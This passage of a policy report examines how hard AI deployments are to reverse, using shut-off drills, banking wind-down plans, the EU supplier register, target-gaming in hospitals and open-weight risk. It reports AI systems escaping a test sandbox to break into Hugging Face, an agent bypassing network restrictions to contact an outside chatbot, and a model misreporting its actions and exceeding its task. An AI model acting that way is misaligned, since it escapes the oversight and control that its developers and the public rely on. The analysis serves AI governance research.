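The reported faults would still have made the deployment harder to undo. An agent that misreports its actions delays detection, which accounts for most of the reversal time in the earlier estimate. An agent that exceeds its task is also more likely to take irreversible actions that nobody asked for. GPT-6.1 Astra was reportedly better than earlier models at finishing difficult tasks without human help, so it might have taken many such actions before anyone checked. Alignment tests can therefore provide evidence about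 reversibility even when developers run them for other purposes.

### Changes after the summer of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI models taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting its Preparedness Framework. The changes include stronger monitoring, earlier alignment and security safeguards, and tougher safeguards in the later stages of training, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the new monitoring adds about 20% to computing costs.

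OpenAI has since proposed or adopted several new conditions. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from 28 September, argues that developers should not continue any reinforcement learning run on a frontier model without structured safety documentation. (Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts.) OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, divides a model's life into research, use by staff, and release to customers. According to a Japanese news report, *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model and its safeguards must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage.

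On 30 November OpenAI proposed that all leading developers agree on limits to how far AI may surpass human abilities. According to News' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* (2026), the first limit would depend on whether a developer can reliably monitor its model's behaviour. Of all these changes, this would help most with reversal, because better monitoring helps developers detect faults sooner. But it wouldn't require a developer to show that it can withdraw the model after detecting a fault.

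OpenAI also offers its strongest cybersecurity and life-science capabilities only to vetted users. It presents this restriction as protection against misuse, but the resulting list of approved users also makes it easier to partially withdraw or restore access, as with Mythos 5.

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's release policy took effect on 8 July, before the company disclosed that its models had broken into real systems during tests. It changed the threshold for automated AI research and the rules for Risk Reports. Developers can change voluntary release conditions quickly, and this was Anthropic's fifth version since February.

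### Promises to respond after release

Developers have made more specific commitments about what they will do after something goes wrong. Each covers only part of the reversal time.

| Commitment | Time | What it covers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's monitoring system | Designed to alert within 30 minutes | From detecting worrying activity to raising the alert |
| OpenAI's Control Room | 35 seconds | From a stop order to the end of the model's output, for research work only |
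| Anthropic's plan for the most severe jailbreaks | At once | The start of the repair, not its end |
| EU Code's incident reports | Two to 15 days, depending on the harm | Telling the authorities, which need not stop the harm |

The 30-minute figure comes from Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident*. The Control Room, which OpenAI introduced on 9 November, works on the servers that run the models, so researchers don't have to build a stop function into each program. Stored permission checks cause the remaining 35-second delay, which OpenAI is trying to cut to zero.

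These figures leave out the time staff take to decide whether to stop a system, which may have caused much of the delay in an incident on 20 September. An agent in training found a gap in its network restrictions and sent questions to an outside chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes, and a person started checking three minutes later, but the company did not stop the work for another two and a half hours. The Control Room could have saved most of that time if staff spent it finding and stopping the right programs, but a 35-second switch would have saved very little if they spent it deciding what to do.

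The 35-second figure also can't be applied to a released model. OpenAI runs its research on systems it controls, whereas shutting off Fable 5 took more than four and a half hours from the order and required a cloud partner to act.

Anthropic's commitments for released models mostly concern jailbreaks. Under a non-binding plan from October 2024, which is still on its policy page (Anthropic, 2026), the company would retrain the classifiers when someone finds a new jailbreak. If a patch isn't ready, it would change the model's instructions in the meantime, as OpenAI did during the GPT-4o episode.

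The draft severity scale that Anthropic published after Fable 5's return goes slightly further. Four scores place a jailbreak at one of five levels, from 0 to 4, and reviewers can then raise the level but not lower it. One reason to raise it is that the jailbreak can't be fixed soon, for example because it exploits a basic ability of the model. A jailbreak that is slow to fix can therefore count as more serious, but only after the model is public and someone has found the jailbreak.

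### How a promise differs from a release condition

A developer must meet a release condition before launch or withhold the model. But customers learn whether it can keep a promise to respond to faults only after a fault appears, when they already depend on the model.

Suppose a developer promises to stop any dangerous use within an hour but launches without running a shutdown drill. Six months later, a fault appears. The developer blocks requests on its own servers within ten minutes, but one cloud partner takes nine hours because nobody there is authorised to act at night. The developer has broken its promise and may not be able to undo what the model did in those nine hours. If a successful drill with every partner had been a condition of release, the developer would have found the problem before it had any customers.

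A promise can still be useful where a release condition would be impractical, such as a condition on how long it takes to fix a jailbreak that nobody has discovered. The developer can only commit to start work on the fix immediately and to restrict the affected feature in the meantime. But it can test before release whether it can restrict that feature, and how long that takes on each platform.

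## Precedents in banking: wind-down plans and supplier exit rules

Financial regulators already assess how hard it would be to undo something many people depend on. US regulators make the largest banks plan for their own failure, and EU regulators make financial firms plan for losing a technology supplier. Withdrawing an AI model involves both problems, because the developer has to shut down its service and its customers have to manage without it.

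### What a living will is for

In the 2008 financial crisis, governments rescued several large banks because they feared the harm their collapse would do to others. The US Congress responded in 2010 with the Dodd-Frank Act, which requires large banks to submit resolution plans, or "living wills", that set out a strategy for winding them up in an orderly way. Gruenberg (2016), in *Determinations and Feedback on Resolution Plans*, wrote as chairman of the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) that large banks should demonstrate they can fail under bankruptcy law at no cost to taxpayers.

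The Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which insures deposits and takes over failed banks, jointly judge banks' wind-down plans. They check whether a bank would have enough capital and cash during a wind-down, who would decide to start it, and whether the bank could close its trading positions. They also check which companies in a banking group run the computer systems that the others need, since those systems must keep working after part of the group fails.

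The agencies grade the weaknesses they find as deficiencies or shortcomings. A deficiency could make the plan unworkable, and the bank must fix it by a deadline. A shortcoming is less serious but still raises doubts about the plan. According to JD Supra, a legal news site, a bank that doesn't fix a deficiency can face stricter capital or liquidity requirements and limits on its growth or activities. If it still hasn't fixed the problem two years later, the agencies can order it to sell parts of its business.

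### Five rejected plans in 2016

The eight largest US banks submitted resolution plans in July 2015, and regulators announced their findings in April 2016. The Federal Reserve's *Agencies announce determinations and provide feedback on resolution plans* (2016) names five banks whose plans they found "not credible" or unable to allow an orderly resolution: Bank of America, Bank of New York Mellon, JPMorgan Chase, State Street and Wells Fargo. Ryan, Alix and colleagues (2016), in *Agencies’ Resolution Plan Feedback*, note that all eight plans had deficiencies, shortcomings or both.

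The Federal Reserve and the FDIC must agree in order to reject a bank's resolution plan. They disagreed about the plans from Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley, according to Cleary Gottlieb's *Federal Reserve and FDIC Find Resolution Plans of Five U.S. Financial Institutions* (2016), so neither bank received a joint rejection.

The five banks had until 1 October to fix their deficiencies. That December, ABA Banking Journal's *Regulators Issue Determinations on Revised SIFI Resolution Plans* (2016) reported that four had succeeded. Wells Fargo still had problems with its legal structure and the services its companies shared. The agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies, and lifted the ban in April 2017 after it submitted a better plan.

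In the same round, the agencies published their feedback letters for the first time. They had previously treated the letters as confidential, according to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Fed, FDIC, and “Not Credible” Resolution Plans* (2016). Publication let other banks see what the agencies would reject.

The results improved in later rounds, although not steadily. RegReport's *Four big banks’ ‘living wills’ (out of eight) still need work* (2017) describes a round in which no bank had to resubmit its plan. But the 2023 plans of four banks had weaknesses in how they would unwind derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on other prices. According to the Federal Reserve's *Agencies publish resolution plan feedback letters* (2026), all four have since fixed these weaknesses. The agencies found no deficiencies or shortcomings in the 2025 plans of the eight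 largest US banks or of 56 foreign banks.

That could mean the banks got better at planning or the agencies got more lenient. The law firm Moore & Van Allen notes that the 2026 letters leave the banks to examine their own capabilities instead of telling them how to refine those capabilities. Jonathan Gould, a bank regulator who sits on the FDIC's board and has criticised the process, abstained from the vote to release the letters, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Banking agencies publish ‘living will’ feedback* (2026).

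### The bank failures of March 2023

None of the eight banks has failed since it started submitting plans, so the plans are untested in a real failure. The closest evidence comes from March 2023, when two smaller US banks, Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, failed within days of each other. The authorities decided that the failures threatened the whole financial system and protected all depositors, including those with deposits above the insurance limit. Regulators had focused their closest scrutiny on the largest banks, which did not include these two.

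Credit Suisse, a much larger Swiss bank, nearly collapsed the same month. In December 2018, US agencies had found shortcomings in the wind-down plans it submitted for its US operations (RegReport, 2018). Swiss regulators had also prepared for its resolution. But the Swiss government arranged a takeover by UBS, with state guarantees, because it feared a wind-down would spread the crisis.

Writing the plans may still have made banks simpler or safer, and having a wind-down available may have strengthened the government's position in the negotiations. But approving a plan doesn't show that anyone will dare to use it. Similarly, a developer could pass every shutdown drill and still hesitate to withdraw a model that hospitals use.

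### The EU register of technology suppliers

The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, covers banks, insurers, investment firms and many other financial companies. Each must keep a register of its contracts with technology suppliers and submit it to its national regulator every year. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2956* (2024) sets out the template for the register, a group of linked tables.

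One table ranks suppliers by their place in the supply chain. A supplier that has a contract with the bank gets rank 1, its subcontractor gets rank 2, and so on. Suppose a bank buys fraud-checking software that uses an AI developer's model through a cloud provider. The software company has rank 1, the cloud provider rank 2 and the AI developer rank 3. The bank must list the subcontractors only if the software supports a "critical or important function" and losing them would harm the software's security or continuity. Even with this limit, the table covers more of the chain than a developer's own customer records, which usually list only direct customers.

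Another table covers the bank's functions. For each one, the bank enters a recovery time objective, which is the number of hours within which it aims to restore the function after a failure. For suppliers that support critical functions, it also fills in an assessment:

| Field in the template | Possible answers |
| --- | --- |
| Substitutability of the supplier | Not substitutable; highly complex; medium complexity; easily substitutable |
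| Reason, if the supplier is not substitutable or highly complex to replace | No real alternatives; difficulty of moving data and work; both |
| Exit plan exists | Yes; no |
| Taking the service back in-house | Easy; difficult; highly complex |
| Impact of losing the service | Low; medium; high; not assessed |
| Alternative supplier identified | Yes; no; not assessed |
| Last audit of the supplier | A date, or a code meaning never |

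Knowing why a supplier has a poor substitutability rating is useful because the remedy depends on the reason. The bank can do little alone if there is no alternative supplier, but if moving is expensive, it can prepare by testing another supplier in advance.

The ratings are coarser than the switching-cost estimates described earlier, and they may not be comparable across firms. Each firm defines terms such as "medium complexity" in a separate table of the template, so one bank might use that label for a move that takes a week and another for a move that takes six months.

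### Exit plans and concentration

A firm must have an exit plan for each supplier that supports a critical function. According to *DORA*, a guide from Austria's financial regulator, the FMA, these plans contain contingency measures, alternative solutions and transition plans, and firms test and regularly check them. Supplier contracts must also cover termination rights and the return of data, according to *Frontier AI and DORA* (2026), a note from the law firm Goodwin.

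The register records only whether an exit plan exists. Suppose a bank aims to restore fraud checks within four hours, but its exit plan involves moving to another AI model, which takes three weeks to test. The bank can truthfully enter "4" and "yes", so its supervisor would have to read the plan or watch a drill to find the problem.

Supervisors also use the registers to find suppliers that many firms depend on. The EU's three financial supervisory authorities, for banks, insurers and securities markets, combine the registers and assess each supplier's importance to the financial system, its role in critical functions and how easily firms could replace it. ESMA's *The European Supervisory Authorities designate critical ICT third-party providers* (2025) explains that a supplier can respond before the authorities make a final decision. In November 2025 they designated 19 suppliers as critical,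 and they now supervise these suppliers directly through information requests, investigations and inspections.

Spending is a weaker sign of concentration. *What the First DORA Incident Report Establishes About Concentration Risk*, an article by the software vendor Mitratech, cites a European Central Bank finding that ten suppliers receive over 30% of large banks' outsourcing budgets. But a model that costs a bank a few thousand euros a month could support its fraud checks, while the bank might easily do without an expensive system for managing office leases.

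The register has a gap that would matter for AI. A bank must state whether it has identified an alternative supplier, but it need not name that supplier. If 300 banks rely on developer A and 250 of them plan to move to developer B, supervisors may not notice that B would receive 250 new customers at once. They would need the names to check whether B could serve that many.

### Early results

The authorities tested the register in 2024 with 1,039 financial firms. Only 6.5% of the registers passed all 116 data checks, although half of the others failed fewer than five, according to ESMA (2024). The format was difficult, and Eurofi (2026), a financial industry forum's publication, reports that many firms also struggled to map their technology dependencies. It adds that companies outside banking found DORA harder because banks already knew most of the requirements.

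*DORA-update 7* (2026), from the Dutch financial markets regulator AFM, reports that the European Banking Authority accepted 40% of registers from AFM-supervised firms in 2025 and 94% in 2026. Firms had learned from the first attempt, many had hired outside help, and in 2026 they could resubmit as often as necessary.

A register can pass even if it is inaccurate. In AFM's *Q&A Session on the DORA Information Register* (2026), the regulator advises firms that don't know where a supplier stores their data to enter the closest country. The register will pass as long as the firm picks one of the available options.

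### Are AI developers in the register?

Financial firms have to list every technology supplier they have a contract with, even advertising platforms, so some AI developers must be on those lists. Supervisors do not appear to have published how many. Dutch supervisors warned in October 2025 that financial firms were increasingly outsourcing critical functions to non-European suppliers, including AI models, according to Central Banking's *Concentrated IT market poses systemic risks, Dutch say*.

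AI services would be awkward to count because none of the template's 19 service types is AI, so a bank would probably list a hosted model as a cloud service. Supervisors could search for OpenAI or Anthropic by name, but they would miss AI inside other products unless the bank had listed the subcontractor. If staff use a free chatbot without a contract, the bank doesn't have to list it.

TLT's *EU regulators designate critical ICT third-party providers under DORA* lists Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft among the 19 critical suppliers in November 2025. All three sell access to AI models. OpenAI and Anthropic were not on the list, but the authorities review it every year and could add an AI developer as banks' use grows.

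Supervisors have started to apply DORA to AI more directly. *Orientierungshilfe KI* (2025), non-binding guidance from the German regulator BaFin, covers how to apply DORA's risk rules to AI systems. In July 2026, the *ESA statement on frontier AI models* (2026) set out ways for firms to reduce technology risks from the most advanced models. The statement creates no new legal duties for AI suppliers, but Goodwin expects them to face more questions about their subcontractors and continuity arrangements. Banks could also ask how much notice they would get before a supplier withdrew a model.

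### What would carry over to AI

Both regimes have fixed requirements, repeated rounds and a supervisor who can send a submission back, but they work at different depths.

| | US living wills | EU supplier register |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who writes it | The bank that might fail | The firms that depend on a supplier |
| How many | 64 in the latest joint review | One for each firm or group that DORA covers |
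| How supervisors check it | Staff review that takes nine or ten months | Automated checks, usually with feedback within a working day |
| What happens after a failure | Corrections, then possible limits on the business | The firm corrects and resubmits the file |

A regulator could divide its work similarly for AI, collecting short, standard answers from many of a model's business customers and examining the developer's own shutdown plan in detail. The customers' answers would show where withdrawing the model would cause harm, and the review of the developer's plan could include drills. Both would work poorly unless the regulator could reject bad submissions, because a firm that expects no consequences has little reason to do more than fill in the form.

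AI models change much faster than banks do. The registers firms submitted in March 2026 listed their contracts as of the end of 2025. A bank that signed its first contract with Anthropic to try Fable 5 in June 2026 would not have reported it until 2027, long after the suspension. If it already had a contract, the register would show the supplier but not the change of model. A nine-month review would also be too slow, since a developer can release several models in that time. A developer could instead have its general shutdown arrangements approved once, then report any changes and the latest drill results before each release.

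AI models also have many users whom no financial regulator supervises. Banks have compliance staff and a legal duty to keep registers, but a small retailer or someone attached to a chatbot has neither. A developer could ask its largest customers for DORA-style ratings, but would have to estimate ratings for other users from surveys and switching drills.

A bank that runs an open-weights model on its own computers may need no exit plan for the developer, and if it downloaded the model for free without a contract, DORA's register may not list the developer at all. Under DORA's approach, this looks like low dependence on a supplier. But if the model turned out to be faulty, the register would not show that the bank has a copy.

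## Would a reversibility threshold work as a release condition?

Banking supervisors can reject a wind-down plan, but the bank keeps operating while it writes a better one. A regulator could be stricter with AI and forbid a release until the model meets set limits on how hard it would be to undo. Such a reversibility threshold might say:

- Every platform that offers the model stops answering within one hour of an order, in a drill that nobody announced.
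- Copies that the developer can't reach would handle at most 5% of the model's use.
- Every hospital, bank and public service that uses the model has tested a fallback.

### The case for a threshold

Tests before release mostly catch the faults that someone thought to look for. A reversibility threshold limits the damage from other faults, because a shut-off works the same way whatever the fault is. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in April 2025, but it had kept the earlier version of GPT-4o, so it could replace the faulty one within about a day of deciding to.

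The earlier example of a cloud partner that takes nine hours to cut off a model shows how much a compulsory drill could matter. If that partner handles 20% of 80,000 irreversible actions a day, agents on its platform take 6,000 such actions in nine hours, compared with about 670 if the cutoff takes one hour.

A regulator can also check a drill more easily than a prediction that a model is safe, because it can watch the drill happen. Without a rule that applies to everyone, a developer that delays its launch by two weeks to run drills may lose customers to a rival that skips them.

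### How a measure fails once it becomes a target

A measure often becomes less useful once people have a reason to score well on it, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways this happens.

| Failure | How it happens | Example with a shut-off limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Regressional | The measure contains random error, so the best scores are partly luck | A developer passes because its only drill fell on a quiet night |
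| Extremal | The measure tracks the goal in ordinary conditions but not at extreme values | To get under five minutes, a developer stops checking that its fallback can carry the load, and customers lose both models |
| Causal | The regulator changes the measure without changing what made it informative | Well-run firms have a named fallback and recover quickly, so the regulator makes every firm name one, and badly run firms name one they have never tried |
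| Adversarial | Someone with different aims manipulates the measure | A developer leaves its slowest platform out of the drill |

Regressional error affects even honest developers. Suppose true shut-off times average 60 minutes across the industry with a standard deviation of 20 minutes, and a single drill adds random error with the same standard deviation. If a developer records 30 minutes in one drill, its true time is about 45 minutes on average. If it averages 30 minutes over four drills, the best estimate of its true time is 36 minutes. Repeated drills reduce the error, but Manheim and Garrabrant say that no inexact measure can avoid it entirely.

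Optimizing a measure too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) prove in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* that the outcome depends on how often the measure and the true goal differ by a very large amount. If large gaps are common enough, more effort on the measure can make the real outcome worse. Shut-off time may be such a measure, since a model with an excellent score could still do enormous damage in its first hour.

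### The four-hour target in English hospitals

English emergency departments have worked under a time limit for two decades. The current standard is that 95% of patients should leave within four hours, whether admitted, sent home or transferred. The Institute for Fiscal Studies' *The four-hour NHS waiting time target saves lives* (2020) used data from 2011 to 2013, when most hospitals were meeting the target. More than 10% of patients left in the last ten minutes before the limit. Without the target, the distribution of departure times would have been smooth.

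Some of that spike came from staff working faster, and average waits fell by about 20 minutes. But admissions also rose by about 12%. Many of the extra patients had minor problems and received little treatment, so hospitals may have admitted them only to stop the clock. The average cost per affected patient rose by £95, or 5%.

The target also seems to have saved lives. The share of affected patients who died within a year fell from 9% to 8.7%, which implies about 15,000 fewer deaths in 2012-13. The gains were largest for conditions where speed matters, such as sepsis and stroke, and the extra admissions didn't seem to explain them. *Saving Lives by Tying Hands* (Gruber, Hoe and Stoye, 2023), the published version of the research, reports a 14% fall in mortality, presumably over a shorter period than a year. So a target can distort behaviour and still do more good than harm.

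In 2009, New Zealand set a six-hour target for emergency department stays. *Gaming New Zealand's Emergency Department Target* (Tenbensel, Jones and colleagues, 2019) looked for false records at four hospitals among patients whose recorded stay was between 360 and 369 minutes. If the records were accurate, about 10% of these stays should have been exactly 360 minutes, the last minute that met the target. At one hospital the share reached 24%. Hospitals also moved patients into short-stay units, which stopped the clock before their care was finished. Gaming grew after the target had produced its real improvements, and it was possible because nobody independent checked the times.

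Ambulance services in England had a similar problem. After whistle-blowers came forward in 2006, an audit found that six of 31 services had misrecorded their response times to the most serious emergencies. According to *Hitting and missing targets by ambulance services for emergency calls*, some did not start the clock when the call came in, and some changed a call's urgency after the job was done.

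A target can also become too hard to meet. The National Audit Office's *Managing the flow of patients through hospital from A&E* (2026) shows that English hospitals last met the 95% four-hour standard in 2013-14 and reached 74.9% in 2025-26. Since 2023 the health service has repeatedly set lower interim targets. The share of patients waiting 12 hours or more rose from about 3% before the pandemic to about 10%. The report links delays to full beds and slow discharges, but a four-hour limit also gives a hospital no credit for treating someone after five hours instead of 13. If most AI developers failed a one-hour limit, a regulator would probably face pressure to loosen it too.

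### Gaming a shut-off limit

A developer could make its shut-off time look shorter by choosing when to start and stop measuring. The Fable 5 shut-off took four hours and 38 minutes measured from the order, but only 69 minutes measured from Anthropic's public notice. A rule would have to define both the start and the end, for example as the receipt of the order and the last successful request on any platform.

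Dependency counts are easier to game, because the developer can change the count without changing how many people depend on the model:

- It could sell to 300 firms through one reseller and report one customer.
- It could offer the same model under two names, so that neither reaches a limit on business users.
- It could encourage people who fine-tune its open-weight model to leave the parent field on Hugging Face blank.

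Unannounced drills would catch a developer that prepares its staff for the test. Suppose that for eight hours each night, a cloud partner has nobody on duty who can cut off a model. A midday drill will never reveal this, but a drill at a random time has a one-in-three chance, and five such drills together have an 87% chance.

Outside auditors could catch other tricks by sending their own test requests to every platform, comparing the platforms in the drill with the developer's contracts, and asking resellers how many firms they serve. With enough drill records, they could also look for the New Zealand pattern of too many results falling exactly on the limit. Tenbensel and colleagues traced the worst gaming to senior managers' strategies more than to frontline staff, so auditors should report to the regulator instead of the managers they are checking.

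Auditors would still miss private copies of the weights and most of the customers' own customers. They also couldn't test whether executives would order a costly shut-off in a real emergency. The hospital evidence suggests that a target can work despite some gaming, but economists could show this only because England records deaths separately from waiting times. A regulator would need to record how long real withdrawals take and compare those times with the times in drills.

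### Open weights and marginal risk

Any strict limit on unreachable copies rules out open-weight releases. If most use of a model happens on downloaded copies, preparation cannot bring the residual share of use down to 5%. The rule would block a small translation model as well as one that could help design a pathogen.

Supporters of openness argue that a release should depend on its marginal risk, meaning the risk it adds beyond what closed models and older tools already allow. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* proposes six steps for estimating this:

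1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out and how.
2. Work out how much of that risk already exists without open models.
3. List the existing defences.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily people could defend against the addition.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

The paper applied these steps to seven misuse studies and found six incomplete. In its own first analyses, it judged that open models added little risk from automated searches for software vulnerabilities, but a lot from sexual images made of real people without their consent. The vulnerability finding is from February 2024 and may not hold for the newest models. Anthropic says that Mythos 5, which it has never released as open weights, can find and exploit vulnerabilities better than all but the most skilled human experts.

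In July 2024, the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), which advises the president on communications policy, found too little evidence either to justify restricting open weights or to rule out restrictions later. It recommended that the government monitor the risks and prepare to act if they grew.

Since then, much of the argument has been about the most capable models. OpenAI tested a worst-case version of its open-weight models in 2025 before releasing them. In 2026, Tse and colleagues argued for more conservative capability triggers for open releases, and the Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model proposed restricting open release of the most capable models. None of these approaches would require banning harmless open models.

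The marginal-risk test can't fully replace a reversibility threshold because, as the paper acknowledges, it covers only known threats, and the main reason for a threshold is to guard against faults nobody has thought of. The paper also says that its framework doesn't weigh benefits against risks or account for what is lost by withholding a model. Open models let a hospital process records without sending them to another company, and let scientists repeat an experiment after the developer has moved on to other models. They can also reduce the number of products that depend on one company's model, which makes some deployments easier to undo.

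A compromise would be to exempt an open-weight model from the limit on copies if its worst-case version scores well below a danger threshold. If the threshold is set relative to existing open models, it needs a fixed baseline. Suppose the rule lets each release score up to five points above the best existing open model, which scores 50. After four releases, the best open model could score 70. If the rule measures every release against the original 50, no exempt model can score above 55.

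### A switch that governments can use

A model that its developer can withdraw easily is also easy for a government to take away. Under a threshold, every developer would have a tested shut-off and an up-to-date list of the platforms where its model runs. Both would help a government that wanted to punish a company or cut off a foreign country.

The order against Fable 5 shows that an authority may have to explain very little. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, reported that the government was worried about a jailbreak that gave access to Mythos 5, and about China's access to the model. Anthropic said the government had shared only verbal evidence. Customers had no way to judge whether those worries were justified.

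Anthropic's objection that recalls like this one would halt new releases across the industry holds only if one narrow jailbreak is enough to trigger a recall. The government may instead have been reacting to a jailbreak combined with an unusually dangerous model, and a standard requiring both would affect only a few releases.

This objection is about the grounds for ordering a withdrawal, not the ability to carry one out. The government withdrew Fable 5 although no law required it to be reversible. Anthropic itself thinks the government should be able to block unsafe releases, through a legal process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". A law that set a reversibility threshold could therefore also require written evidence, a published standard of severity, an expiry date for each order and a quick appeal. Anthropic and its partners have drafted a severity scale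 for jailbreaks that could be a starting point for the standard, although a regulator shouldn't simply adopt a scale written by the companies it regulates.

Legal limits on orders would not remove the danger completely. If developers could sort users by nationality, a government could cut off foreigners more easily. A strict limit on unreachable copies would add to this power, because a government can't remotely switch off a model that people run on their own computers.

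### Harm that a fast shut-off can't limit

A fast shut-off doesn't help if the first failure is catastrophic or the fault stays hidden. A model could pass every shut-off drill and still subtly mislead its users for a year.

A good drill result may even make developers less careful. Suppose a faulty release causes a loss of 100 without a fast shut-off and 50 with one, and 10% of releases are faulty. The fast shut-off cuts the expected loss from 10 to 5. If the developer then relies on it and tests less, so that 20% of releases are faulty, the expected loss returns to 10.

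A reversibility threshold should be an additional release condition, so a developer that passes the drill should still have to pass every capability and alignment test it would face without the threshold. Otherwise, a model like GPT-6.1 Astra might qualify for release on shut-off time alone.

A threshold can include a record-keeping condition for hidden faults. Anthropic, for example, kept Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days so that it could investigate jailbreaks. With 30-day records, a developer that discovers a fault 20 days after release can find everyone the fault affected, but by day 60 the records for the first 30 days are gone. Keeping records for longer would help with repairs but would also create a privacy risk.

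### Limits on uncertain numbers

With a fixed limit, a small measurement error can change the release decision. In Waghmare and Sufi's registry, 21% or about 31% of the tools are irreversible, depending on who labels them. A limit of 25% would allow an agent with those tools under the first set of labels and block it under the second.

Sample size causes a similar problem. If an agent makes no irreversible errors in 3,000 test tasks, the developer can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 0.1%. But a rule that required zero errors in such a test would reject an agent with a true rate of 0.05%, half the limit, 78% of the time. A larger test that tolerates a few errors would be fairer, but it would take longer and cost more.

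These problems are much smaller for shut-off drills, which can be timed directly, than for detection time. A regulator could therefore set limits on the quantities that developers can rehearse and ask only for a range on the others.

### Meta's risk score for code changes

Meta already uses a score to decide which changes to its software can go out. *Moving Faster and Reducing Risk* (Abreu, Murali and colleagues, 2024) describes a model that predicts how likely a code change is to cause a severe fault for users. The version in production at the time was a logistic regression, a simple statistical formula, which used about a dozen facts, such as how many files the change touches and how much experience its author has with them.

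Meta blocks a larger share of changes when a fault would be harder to fix or would affect more people, rather than applying one fixed limit. Abreu and colleagues tested Meta's formula on past changes.

| When Meta applies it | Share of changes it holds back | Share of severe faults caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Normal days | None | None |
| Weekends, when fewer engineers are available | Riskiest 5% | 18.7% |
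| Periods of medium impact on users | Riskiest 10% | 27.9% |
| Busiest periods, such as Black Friday | Riskiest 50% | 84.6% |

Suppose engineers submit 1,000 changes and 20 would cause severe faults. Holding back the 100 changes rated riskiest would catch five or six of the 20, compared with two if Meta chose 100 at random. Holding back the riskiest 500 would still miss about three. A language model that Meta trained on past faults did better, catching about 42% of severe faults when 10% of changes were held back.

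An engineer whose change is held back can revise it, wait until the restriction ends, or ask managers for an exception on one of several standard grounds. Before it used the score, Meta sometimes froze nearly all changes to important code during busy periods. Meta reports that during one event in 2024 its engineers released more than 10,000 changes that a freeze would have blocked, with "minimal production impact". "Minimal" is Meta's own description, and the company doesn't give the number of faults.

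Prime Video, Amazon's streaming service, has built a similar tool. *Deployment Risk Assessment Using Diff-Aware Features* (2026) reports that about 93% of the changes the tool flagged were risky, but that it missed about 21% of the risky ones. The test used past data, and a trial during live events was still to come.

The comparison with AI releases is limited. Meta trained its score on a long record of code changes and faults, while an AI developer releases a few models a year and the public record of failed releases is short. Missing 15% of severe faults may be acceptable when engineers can usually reverse a bad code change, but not for an open-weight model with dangerous abilities. Meta's most useful idea for AI is to make the rule stricter when a failure would do more harm.

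### Three designs

A regulator could set one fixed threshold for all models, require developers to publish their figures without setting a limit, or set stricter limits for more capable models. The table applies each design to two hypothetical releases, using the one-hour and 5% limits from the start of this section.

| Design | Hosted model with a two-hour shut-off | Small open-weight translation model | Main weakness |
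| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed threshold | Blocked | Blocked | Stops harmless releases |
| Published figures only | Allowed, and customers see the two hours | Allowed, with a warning that nobody can recall it | A developer can publish a bad figure and release anyway |
| Limits that rise with capability | Blocked only if the model is highly capable | Allowed | Depends on accurate capability tests |

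There is some support in health care for publishing figures without setting a limit. Hamblin and Shuker (2020) argue in *Beyond Targets*, a reply to the New Zealand study, that tight central targets can mislead and don't restore trust. They would rather have central agencies, local providers and patients agree on measures together. Publication also helps customers such as hospitals choose a model with a faster shut-off and a better fallback. But publication alone may not prevent gaming. New Zealand's government relied more on published results and informal pressure than on financial penalties like England's, and its hospitals still manipulated their figures.

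Limits that tighten with capability seem the best of the three. They exempt harmless open models and put the strictest conditions on models whose faults could do the most damage. Their weak point is that a developer whose model is near the boundary between levels gains from testing it less thoroughly, so independent testers would have to check capability as well as shut-off time.

The regulator would still have to choose the limits, and today a one-hour limit would be little more than a guess. It could collect figures for a year first and then base the limits on what good developers achieve. But developers who know that their results will determine the limits have a reason to run slow drills that year. The regulator could reduce this problem by running some of the drills itself.
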